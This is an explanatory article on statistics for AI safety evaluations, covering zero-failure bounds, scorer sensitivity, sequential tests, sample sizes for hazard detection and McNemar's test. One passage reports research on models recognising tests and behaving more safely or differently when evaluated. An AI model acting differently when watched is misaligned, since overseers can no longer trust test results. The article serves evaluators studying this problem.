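Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 0.58% for 520 trials. It is still usable for 12 trials, where it gives 25% and the exact limit is 22%. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that no participant in a clinical trial had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature has discussed the rule since 1975.

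Solving for n instead gives the number of clean trials that a claim requires, ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, recommended this for planning small drug trials. Up to 31% of patients on an initial dose of the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also take a protective drug and none loses hearing, this shows with 90% confidence that the rate with the added drug is below 31%. Safety claims about AI usually concern much lower rates. At 95% confidence, it takes 299 clean trials to show a harm rate below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Even the lower rates can matter, because at 0.1% a service that answered a million such requests a day would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs daily.

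A zero-failure requirement also rejects many acceptable models. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of 299 clean trials in a row. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model needs a true rate of about 0.075%, a thirteenth of the limit. Evaluators who expect an occasional failure can plan a larger test that allows one, which takes 473 trials to show a rate below 1%.

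Without such a calculation, a lack of failures in a small sample can easily be mistaken for evidence that a system is safe. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how a model responded to a software tool that was set to fail at random at several rates. At the three lowest rates (0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%), the tool did not fail in any of the 90 test cells. Each cell had at most 50 trials, and even at 0.1% there is a 95% chance that 50 trials contain no failure. On a graph, these empty cells would have looked just like an effect that disappears at low rates.

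### When scoring misses failures

A clean result means only that the scorers recorded no failure. For a similar reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied.

If scoring catches a share s of harmful outputs, each trial produces a recorded failure with probability ps instead of p. The chance of recording no failures in n trials is (1 − ps)^n, and the upper limit on p becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s, or about 3/(ns). If a judge catches half of harmful outputs, the limit for 520 trials with no recorded failures doubles from 0.57% to 1.15%, and the number of such trials needed to support a limit of 1% doubles from 299 to 598.

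Veterinary authorities use the same formula to decide whether a country is free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, give the chance of finding at least one case as 1 − (1 − ps)^n, where p is the lowest prevalence the authorities want to be sure of detecting. The formula assumes no false alarms, which is reasonable if someone rechecks every positive. However, rechecking only the positives doesn't find cases the test missed.

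The value of s is itself an estimate, often from very few examples. The sensitivity of the screen for the chatbot Ash, for example, could be as low as 54%. For a scorer validated no better than that, a cautious upper limit on the failure rate after 520 clean trials would be 0.57%/0.54, or about 1.1%. The confidence in this combined limit is at least 92.5%, because either of the two estimates may be wrong. The harmful outputs in the validation set also need to resemble the ones the tested model would produce. A scorer that catches 90% of crude failures may miss most of the subtle ones, and if it never catches some type of harm, a test with no recorded failures puts no limit on how often that type occurs.

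### How far a clean result should shift belief

The upper limit separates the harm rates that a clean result excludes from those it doesn't. A regulator may also want to know how much more confident to be that a model is acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two hypotheses: an elevated harm rate p, and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The test multiplies the odds of elevated risk by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For a clean result, it is:

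[ (1 − p) / (1 − rp) ]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

A test with no failures is evidence against a hypothesis that predicts several failures, but it barely distinguishes between two hypotheses that both predict none. The table gives the factor by which each result changes the odds, calculated from Kaur's figures for 520 trials.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 times, toward the lower rate | 6.8 times, toward the lower rate |
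| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 times, toward the lower rate | 1.8 times, toward the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 times, toward the lower rate | 1.5 times, toward the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 times, toward the lower rate | 1.9 times, toward the higher rate |

Someone who initially puts the probability of elevated risk at 50% should lower it to 7% after a test with no failures in the first case, but only to 49% in the last.

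Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety from a fixed set of prompts, the ceiling is the factor produced by a test with no failures, because any failure would weaken the case for safety. Regrading or regrouping the recorded results cannot raise the ceiling.

Solving the likelihood ratio for n shows that a clean test needs about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) trials to multiply the odds of elevated risk by a factor τ (0.1 for a tenfold reduction). Kaur's first theorem states that a clean test can provide the required evidence if the budget covers that many trials. The second states that if the budget doesn't cover them, no clean test within it can provide that evidence, however varied its prompts. With a budget of 100,000 independent trials and r at one half, a clean test can't even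 halve the odds for harm rates below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, but it is useful because evaluators can do the calculation before they run the test.

Shifting the odds tenfold from a 1% failure rate toward 0.5% takes 458 clean trials, more than the 299 that exclude 1% at the 5% level. It takes more because a model with a 0.5% failure rate would probably fail at least once in 458 trials too, so a clean result counts somewhat against both rates. The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. If deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, the odds of elevated risk have to fall to 1 to 100 before deploying is better. When the lower rate is half the elevated one, that takes 915 clean trials for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

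One failure multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by approximately (1/r) × e^(−np(1 − r)). The first factor reflects that a failure is 1/r times as likely at the elevated rate, and the second accounts for the other trials, which had no failures. One failure and a clean test shift the odds equally in opposite directions when np(1 − r) is half of ln(1/r). With 520 trials and r = 1/2, this happens at a harm rate of 0.13%. For rarer harms, one failure shifts the odds more than a clean test does, and as the harm rate falls, its factor approaches 2 while the clean test's factor approaches 1.

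Kaur describes the clean test as the stronger evidence for more common harms, but it outweighs a single failure's evidence of danger only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 trials also favors the lower rate, because the elevated rate predicts more failures than that. These figures assume that the lower rate is half the elevated one. For rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, one failure raises the odds of elevated risk about sixfold, while a clean result lowers them by a factor of only 1.6.

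A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output. Unless it is a scoring error, one such failure disproves the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, whereas no number of trials without failures can prove that claim.

### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Testers who adapt their attacks to a model's answers can get far more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts provides. Kaur extends the formula to this kind of testing by replacing the two harm rates with the probabilities that the whole procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the harm rates per prompt are 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one, a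 fixed benchmark needs about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to reduce the odds as much.

If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5, and five independent failures together give less evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team. If it succeeds against 90% of both acceptable and unsafe models, its failure gives no evidence either way. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in all three cases, so that rate alone doesn't show whether a procedure is useful.

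These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to measure. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators need a reference model they know has the dangerous capability. The rate against acceptable models is harder still to measure, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. Evaluators also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed.

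### The assumptions behind the limit

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. If 520 prompts come from templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is 153. The upper limit on the harm rate is then about 2%, instead of the 0.57% for independent prompts. Kaur warns that this adjustment is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each template's harm rate from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 1.2%. The larger problem is that a test with no failures can't show how failures cluster, so evaluators have to take the correlation from other tests or assume a high value. At a correlation of 1, the 520 prompts count as 21 and the limit is 13%.

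Tests that sample several answers to the same prompt also need careful interpretation. Kaur cites an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 2 that sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful answers for four prompts. The evaluation did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not a rate per answer, which matters because users receive individual answers.

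The limit assumes a fixed harm rate, p, but the prompts don't all have to be equally dangerous. If evaluators draw them at random from some population, p is the average rate over that population. A low average can still include a category with a high harm rate. A system that caught both of the written suicide risks in the running example could still miss up to 78% of such cases. The limit also applies only to the model version, settings and scoring method in the test. If developers fix a failure and rerun the same prompts, a result with no failures mostly shows that the system now handles those prompts.

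A model may fail only on requests that are missing from the test, in which case a clean result places no limit on its harm rate in use. Olmo-3.1-32B had no failures on the 200 original prompts in Neuwinger and colleagues' benchmark, which gives an upper limit of 1.5%, but its harm rate on the translated versions was 13.7%. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is partly deliberate, since such tests imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. If the attacks are harder than any real user would attempt, a clean result could even be a conservative guide to the harm rate in use. To check this, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

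A test with no failures is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same when tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a signal in the internal states of six open-weight models that distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. The prompts also differed in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences. At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness of being tested, so reading the answers is a poor way to detect it. They also note that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

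How much test awareness changes behavior is less clear. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in some cases saw more misaligned actions. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. If a model switches to safer behavior whenever it detects a test, running more trials only measures that safer behavior more precisely.

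### Stopping a test early

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at a rate of p₀ or more, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims the model is safe. If the model never succeeds in n trials, the p-value is (1 − p₀)^n, and 299 trials are again just enough to reject a rate of 1% at the 5% level.

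They also provide corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each needs 528 clean trials instead of 299 to keep the chance of any false claim of absence below 5%. An evaluator who will clear the model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need the correction, because a model with a dangerous capability already has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability.

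The error rate of a fixed-size test holds only if the evaluators choose the size in advance. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one failure, and continue to 473, the size at which one failure is acceptable. After a second failure they continue to 628, and after a third to 773. Each test would be valid alone, but together they give a model with a true failure rate of 1% four chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5.0% with the first test to 7.6%, 9.3% and then 10.7% with the extensions. If the evaluators could keep extending the test without limit, the model would eventually pass.

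Sequential tests account for evaluators checking the results repeatedly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two rates, such as 1% and 0.1%. After each trial, the evaluators calculate how many times more probable the results so far are at the lower rate than at the higher one. If this ratio reaches an upper boundary, they stop and declare the capability absent. If it reaches a lower boundary, they stop without drawing that conclusion.

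*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) explains a related family of tests in terms of betting. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on every trial. If the null hypothesis is true, no bet is favorable, and a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. Evaluators can therefore reject the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20, no matter how often they check the results. In the comparison of 1% with 0.1%, the likelihood ratio can serve as the gambler's wealth. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure divides it by ten. Without failures, the wealth reaches 20 after 332 trials, and one failure adds about 255 more.

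Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. Such a saving is possible compared with fixed tests that allow some failures. For example, 332 trials is 30% fewer than the 473 required by the test that allows one failure. No saving is possible compared with the 299-trial test, because no test with a 5% error rate can exclude a rate of 1% after fewer than 299 clean trials. A sequential test is therefore most useful when evaluators expect a low but nonzero failure rate and can accept an occasional long run.

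Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, convert any fixed-size test into one that evaluators can stop early. At each step, they calculate the probability that the full test would reject the null hypothesis if all remaining data came from that hypothesis, and they stop once this probability is high enough. For estimates, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals with a stated probability of containing the true value at every sample size. Evaluators can stop when the interval is narrow enough for their purpose.

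## Choosing how many examples to label

A plan to label 400 examples is incomplete until it states how many of them will be hazards, because only hazards provide evidence about sensitivity. Buderer (1996), in *Statistical Methodology*, gave researchers on medical tests a way to plan for this. They calculate how many people with the disease they need, then use the share of people who have it to work out how many to enroll. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary institute, uses the same method and remarks that people still routinely overlook the point. For one AI system, the procedure is:

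1. State the claim and its threshold, such as "this system catches more than 80% of hazards in patient messages".
2. Choose the tolerated error rates, by convention a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a false negative (80% power). If the aim is an estimate, choose a margin of error instead.
3. State the sensitivity you expect, based on a pilot or earlier data and never on the final test.
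4. Calculate the number of hazards.
5. If the hazards come in related groups, multiply by the design effect.
6. Divide by the base rate to get the number of examples to label.
7. Repeat the calculation for specificity, using harmless examples, and take the larger total.

### Planning for a precise estimate

If the aim is to estimate sensitivity to within a margin d, the number of hazards comes from solving the Wald interval for n:

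n = 1.96² × S(1 − S) / d²

S is the expected sensitivity. If S is 90% and the margin is 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138.3, which rounds up to 139 hazards. At the 6% base rate of the real messages in the running example, finding 139 hazards means labeling 139/0.06, or about 2,317 messages. If three physicians label each message, they make nearly 7,000 judgments.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of hazards needed, as Malhotra and Indrayan (2010) point out in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*. A 10-point margin takes 35 hazards, and a 2.5-point margin takes 554. The number also depends on the expected sensitivity. A 5-point margin takes 246 hazards if the system catches 80% of them, and 385 in the worst case, a sensitivity of 50%.

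Because the formula is based on the Wald interval, it gives sample sizes that are somewhat too small at high sensitivities. Oliveira, Subtil and Gonçalves (2020), in *Common Medical and Statistical Problems*, warn about basing sample sizes on this interval. If a system catches 125 of 139 hazards, the Wilson interval runs from 83.8% to 93.9%, so its lower limit is six points below the estimate. A planning table in *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* lists 158 cases for an expected sensitivity of 90% and an interval 10 points wide, which is about what a Clopper-Pearson interval requires. At a 6% base rate, finding the extra 19 hazards requires labeling more than 300 additional messages.

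Dividing the required number of hazards by the base rate gives a sample size that yields enough hazards only on average. About half of all random samples of 2,317 messages would contain fewer than 139 hazards, and a 90% chance of finding at least 139 requires about 2,570 messages. Alternatively, evaluators can keep labeling until they reach the quota. This doesn't bias the sensitivity estimate as long as the decision to stop depends only on the number of hazards found, not on the system's results.

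A sample size based on an average base rate can also leave too few cases of the rarer types. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) tested for many infections at once and based its sample size on an average prevalence of 10%. This did not guarantee enough cases of the rarer infections, so the researchers had planned to add archived and artificially prepared specimens. Rarer types of hazard can run short in the same way. A 5-point margin for each of the 18 categories in the running example would take about 2,500 hazards, but the set contains only two suicide risks.

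Published sample-size calculations are worth checking. The respiratory study's protocol required 1,463 people, but its own assumptions give 1,383, and the researchers could not reproduce the higher figure. A model example in EQUATOR Network's *Intended sample size* describes a plan to recruit 600 people for a study of colon scans, assuming a prevalence of 12% and a sensitivity of 80%, with a margin of about 8 points on the sensitivity. Only 72 of those people would be expected to have the condition, which gives a 95% margin of 9.2 points. A margin of 8 points would take about 800 people.

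### Planning to exceed a threshold

A precise estimate may still not support a claim. Suppose a system truly catches 90% of hazards and its developers want to show that it catches more than 85%. With 139 hazards, the margin of error is 5 points, so the lower limit averages about 85% and the developers have about an even chance of showing this. They would need about 283 hazards for an 80% chance.

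For a threshold S₀ and an expected sensitivity S₁, the usual approximation is:

n = [ 1.645 × √( S₀(1 − S₀) ) + 0.842 × √( S₁(1 − S₁) ) ]² / (S₁ − S₀)²

Showing that sensitivity is above 80% when it is really 90% requires n = (1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.3)² / 0.1² = 82.9, or 83 hazards. The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.842 to 80% power. At a 6% base rate, finding 83 hazards means labeling about 1,380 messages.

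The two terms in the brackets divide up the 10-point gap between 80% and 90%. With 83 hazards, a system that catches exactly 80% has a 5% chance of scoring about 7.2 points or more too high, so the pass mark has to be about 87.2%. A system that catches 90% has a 20% chance of scoring more than 2.8 points too low, which would put it below that mark. A stricter error rate widens one of these allowances, so more hazards are needed. Cutting the risk of a false positive to 2.5% takes 108 hazards, and raising power to 90% takes 109.

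The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly different answer. With 83 hazards, a system must catch at least 73 to pass. A system with 80% sensitivity passes 4.1% of the time, and one with 90% sensitivity passes 79.5% of the time, just short of the 80% power target. With 82 hazards, power is higher, at 80.6%, because 72 catches are enough. As n grows, power drops slightly with each extra hazard, then jumps when the rule can allow one more miss. Power falls below 80% again at 92 and 93 hazards and stays above 80% from 94 onward.

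Flahault, Cadilhac and Thomas (2005), in *Sample size calculation should be performed for design accuracy*, published tables of exact numbers for diagnostic studies. Kohl, in *Power Calculations for Diagnostic Tests*, documents a free function for the same calculation in the programming language R, and corrects mistakes in the formulas printed with those tables. Kohl's function returns the number from which power never again falls below the target. In one of Kohl's examples, this is 102 cases, although 93 would also reach the target. The safer number is useful because evaluators rarely end up with exactly the number of hazards they planned. The search takes a few lines:

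```
for n = 1 to 1000:
    k = smallest number of catches such that
        P(k or more catches | n hazards, sensitivity S0) <= 0.05
    power[n] = P(k or more catches | n hazards, sensitivity S1)
answer = smallest n such that power[m] >= 0.80 for all m from n to 1000
```

The table gives the number of hazards from the approximate formula, followed by the number from this exact search.

| Claim | True sensitivity 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
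|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 83 / 94 | 32 / 37 | 19 / 22 | 16 / 14 |
| Above 90% | not possible | 184 / 203 | 59 / 61 | 42 / 46 |
| Above 95% | not possible | not possible | 253 / 286 | 123 / 124 |

The number of hazards needed depends most on the gap between the threshold and the true sensitivity, so developers may be tempted to assume a high sensitivity to keep the study small. A developer who expects a sensitivity of 98% would plan to label 61 hazards to show that it exceeds 90%. If the true sensitivity is 95%, the claim still holds, but the study has only 41% power to show it.

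All these numbers assume independent hazards. If the hazards instead fall into the 18 categories of the running example, with a correlation of 0.1 within each category, the precise estimate requires about 550 hazards rather than 139. Multiplying 139 by its design effect of 1.67 gives only 232, because the design effect grows as more hazards are added to each category. Spreading the hazards over 39 categories, with five in each, would reduce the requirement to 195.

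### Plans that allow no misses

The smallest test that can show a sensitivity above 90% uses 29 hazards and requires the system to catch them all. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would catch all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹).

This plan requires few labeled hazards, but, like a zero-failure test of a harm rate, it often fails good systems. A system with a sensitivity of 95% catches all 29 hazards only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹), and one with 98% does so 56% of the time. A system needs a true sensitivity of 99.2% to have an 80% chance of passing. The 203-hazard plan allows 13 misses, so a system with 95% sensitivity passes about 86% of the time.

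A failed zero-miss test also provides little information about the system. Catching 28 of 29 hazards is an observed sensitivity of 97%, which is no evidence that the true sensitivity is below 90%. Repeating the test with 29 new hazards until the system passes does not solve the problem, because a system that catches exactly 90% of hazards has a 21% chance of passing at least one of five such tests.

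### Adding hazards by writing or screening

Evaluators can avoid labeling thousands of harmless messages by enriching the set, which means including a larger share of hazards than real use contains. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), written for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, accepts that testing in clinical conditions may be impractical when a disease is very rare. If three physicians each label 139 hazards written for the purpose, they make 417 judgments, about a seventeenth of the number needed with random messages.

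Evaluators can also enrich a set by using a quick screen to choose which real messages to label. If every message has a known chance of selection, they can still estimate performance in real use by weighting each labeled message by 1 divided by that chance.

Suppose a team has 10,000 messages, including 600 hazards, and can afford to label 1,000. A random sample would contain about 60 hazards. A keyword screen flags 1,000 of the messages, and 480 of these are hazards. The team labels a random quarter of the flagged messages and a random twelfth of the others:

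| | Messages | Labeled | Hazards found | Caught by the system | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screen | 1,000 | 250 | 120 | 108 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 750 | 10 | 5 | 12 |

The system caught 113 of the 130 hazards, or 87%, but this overstates its sensitivity in real use because the sample overrepresents flagged hazards, which are easier to catch. The weighted estimate is (108 × 4 + 5 × 12) / (120 × 4 + 10 × 12) = 492/600, or 82%. If the team had labeled only flagged messages, it would have reported 90%. The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests calls this verification bias and says the simple formula for sensitivity is wrong when only some subjects are checked against the reference standard.

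The sample has more than twice as many hazards as 1,000 random messages would, but the standard error of its weighted estimate is only slightly lower, at about 4.4 points instead of 5.0. About three quarters of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where ten sampled hazards represent 120. Screening therefore helps most when the screen misses few hazards.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system at Pinterest that estimates what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. Each item's chance of selection depends on how often people viewed it and on a risk score from a safety model, with a small minimum so that every item can be selected. This raised the share of violations in the labeled samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In simulations, selecting in proportion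 to the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than simple proportional selection, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected received very large weights.

Hazard examples written for an evaluation have no selection probability, so weighting cannot make them a sample of real messages. Evaluators who know how common each category of hazard is in real use can weight the categories to match, but this corrects only the mix of categories, not any difference in clarity between written and real messages.

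That difference matters because a system's sensitivity depends on the mix of cases it is tested on. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to select clear-cut cases, a problem called spectrum bias. Suppose a system catches 98% of obvious hazards and 70% of subtle ones. In a written set where 90% of the hazards are obvious, its sensitivity is 95%, and it will probably pass the 203-hazard test for "above 90%". If half of real hazards are subtle, its sensitivity in use is 84%. A test set can also make sensitivity look too low, for example when evaluators deliberately collect cases that earlier models got wrong.

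McKinney and colleagues suggest selecting consecutive real patient messages, which brings in the ambiguous ones. A sensible compromise is to use written examples for rare hazard categories and report them separately from a random or weighted sample of real messages. Pooling the two gives a sensitivity for a mix of cases that doesn't occur in real use.

### Specificity and false alarms

Specificity depends only on harmless examples. To estimate it to within d, evaluators use the same formula with specificity in place of sensitivity, then divide the result by 1 minus the base rate. This number is usually easy to reach in a random sample. The respiratory study needed 1,383 people for a 5-point margin on a sensitivity of 90%, but only 82 for the same margin on a specificity of 95%.

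However, a 5-point margin is far too loose when hazards are rare. The number of false alarms is the false-alarm rate multiplied by a very large number of harmless messages. The table shows the share of alarms that are false for a system that catches 90% of hazards.

| Base rate | 10% of harmless messages flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 64% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.05% | 99.6% | 96% | 69% |

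The lower base rate is OpenAI's figure for messages with signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At that rate, 50 of 100,000 messages are hazards, and the system catches 45. A false-alarm rate of 1% adds about 1,000 false alarms, so a reviewer would read about 23 flagged messages to find one real hazard. Whether a specificity of 99% is good enough depends on how many people are available to read the flagged messages.

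Rare errors by the labeler have the same effect. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a labeler that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items produces about as many false detections as true ones.

Evaluators should therefore choose the margin for specificity based on the workload they can accept. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 harmless examples. Showing that the rate is below 1% when it is 0.5% takes about 1,990. A random sample of 2,317 messages would include about 2,180 harmless ones, which is enough for either. An enriched set usually wouldn't have enough, and the physician in the running example wrote only 68 harmless cases.

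Those 68 cases also show that specificity depends on where the examples come from. Qwen correctly classified 46 of them as harmless (68%), compared with 170 of the 188 harmless real messages (90%). Basu and colleagues give intervals of 56% to 78% and 86% to 94%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The written cases may resemble hazards more closely than routine messages do. The overall specificity of 84% combines the two groups, so it depends on how many of each the researchers included.

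A plan that requires both sensitivity and specificity to pass also needs more power for each. Two independent tests with 80% power both succeed only 64% of the time. In *What FDA Reviewers Will Ask About Your Sensitivity/Specificity Sample Size*, Shrestha and Dahal (2026) work through an example of a device that must pass both tests with 90% probability, which requires about 95% power for each. With 15% prevalence and 10% of the data expected to be unusable, a budget of 250 patients would yield about 34 with the condition, but the plan requires 179.

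### When the budget is too small

Evaluators who can't label enough examples can often support a weaker claim. Suppose they can label only 40 hazards and expect a sensitivity of 95%. A claim of "above 90%" would require the system to catch all 40, which it would do only 13% of the time. A claim of "above 80%" allows up to three misses, which gives the test 86% power. They have to choose the lower threshold before the test, because picking the highest threshold that the results clear raises the risk of a false positive.

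Evaluators can also narrow the claim to one type of hazard and spend the whole budget on it. This is better than spreading 40 hazards over 18 categories if one category causes most of the harm, but the result provides no evidence about the other 17.

If evaluators cannot label enough examples to test a useful threshold, they can still report an estimate. For example, they could write, "The system caught 11 of 12 real hazards (92%; 95% Wilson interval 65% to 99%). The study was too small to show whether sensitivity exceeds 80%." Such a result can help others plan a larger test, and later studies can add to it if the evaluators publish the counts and describe how they selected the examples.

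Small samples are much better at showing that a system is bad than at showing that it is good. A test with 20 hazards has 87% power to show that a system with 50% sensitivity falls short of 80%. In the running example, Qwen caught 3 of 12 real hazards, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its sensitivity on such messages is below 53%, given the original scoring. A team with a small budget can therefore start with a few dozen real hazards and pay for a larger study only if the system does well on them.

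## Comparing two safety methods on the same examples

In the running example, steering with the truthfulness vector at its highest strength raised the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80 of 144, or from 45% to 56%. The 95% Wilson intervals are 37% to 53% without steering and 47% to 63% with it. A paired test, which compares the two results on each hazard, gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't mean the improvement was due to chance.

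### Why overlapping intervals mislead

If two sensitivities come from separate sets of hazards and each has a standard error of s, each 95% interval extends 1.96s either side of its estimate, so the intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, so a difference of 2.77s is significant at the 5% level. Requiring a gap between the intervals is therefore like requiring p < 0.006. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* explains, for household health surveys, that the difference is significant if two 95% intervals don't overlap, but may or may not be significant if they do. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* (2026) lists the belief that overlapping intervals rule out a significant difference as a common misreading of confidence intervals.

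The overlap is even less informative here because Qwen faced the same 144 hazards both times. If the set happened to contain unusually hard hazards, both scores would be lower, but the difference between them would change little. For two methods A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is zero for separate sets of hazards and usually positive for a shared set. If we treat the two Qwen results as if they came from separate sets, the difference of 10.4 points has a standard error of 5.9 points and p is about 0.08. Including the covariance reduces the standard error to 3.2 points. An unpaired study would need about 480 hazards per method to be as precise.

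Other comparisons of language models show similar benefits from pairing. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether versions of a model that are cheaper to run give worse answers. They calculate that ignoring the pairing would typically overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found that pairing cut the number of test items needed to about a quarter.

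### McNemar's test

A paired comparison starts from a table that classifies each hazard by both results:

| | Caught with steering | Missed with steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught without steering | 61 | 4 | 65 |
| Missed without steering | 19 | 60 | 79 |
| Total | 80 | 64 | 144 |

The difference in sensitivity is (61 + 19)/144 − (61 + 4)/144. The 61 hazards that both methods caught cancel, which leaves (19 − 4)/144. Only the 23 hazards on which the methods disagreed affect the difference. These 23 hazards are 16% of the total, a share called the discordance.

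If steering doesn't change Qwen's true sensitivity, any change in a hazard's result is equally likely to be a correction or a loss. The number of corrections among the 23 changes then behaves like the number of heads in 23 coin tosses. The probability of 19 or more heads is 0.13%, and doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.0026. This is the exact version of McNemar's test (1947). The version for larger samples uses the bell curve and compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with 3.84, the cutoff for p = 0.05, where b is the number of corrections and c the number of losses. Here the statistic is 15²/23, or 9.8.

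With fewer than six changed results, the exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level, however many hazards the study has. Five changes in the same direction give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. The mid-p version is less strict because it counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives 0.031 for those five changes and 0.0015 for the steering result.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test gives a false positive in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test averaged 2.0% and the mid-p test 3.5%, and neither exceeded 5% in any scenario. The bell-curve version averaged 4.3% and slightly exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios. The continuity-corrected bell-curve version, which Basu and colleagues used, was as conservative as the exact test. Fagerland and colleagues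 recommend the mid-p test, as does Arawjo for small AI evaluations. The exact test is a reasonable choice when evaluators need a guaranteed error rate, provided they choose it in advance.

A p-value doesn't show how large the improvement is, so a report also needs an interval for the difference. Each hazard contributes +1 if steering corrects it, −1 if steering loses it and 0 otherwise. With discordance q and a mean difference of d, the variance of this score is q − d². Arawjo recommends an interval devised by Bonett and Price, which first adds one imaginary correction and one imaginary loss to the data:

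d = (b − c)/(n + 2),  q = (b + c + 2)/(n + 2),  interval: d ± 1.96 × √( (q − d²)/(n + 2) )

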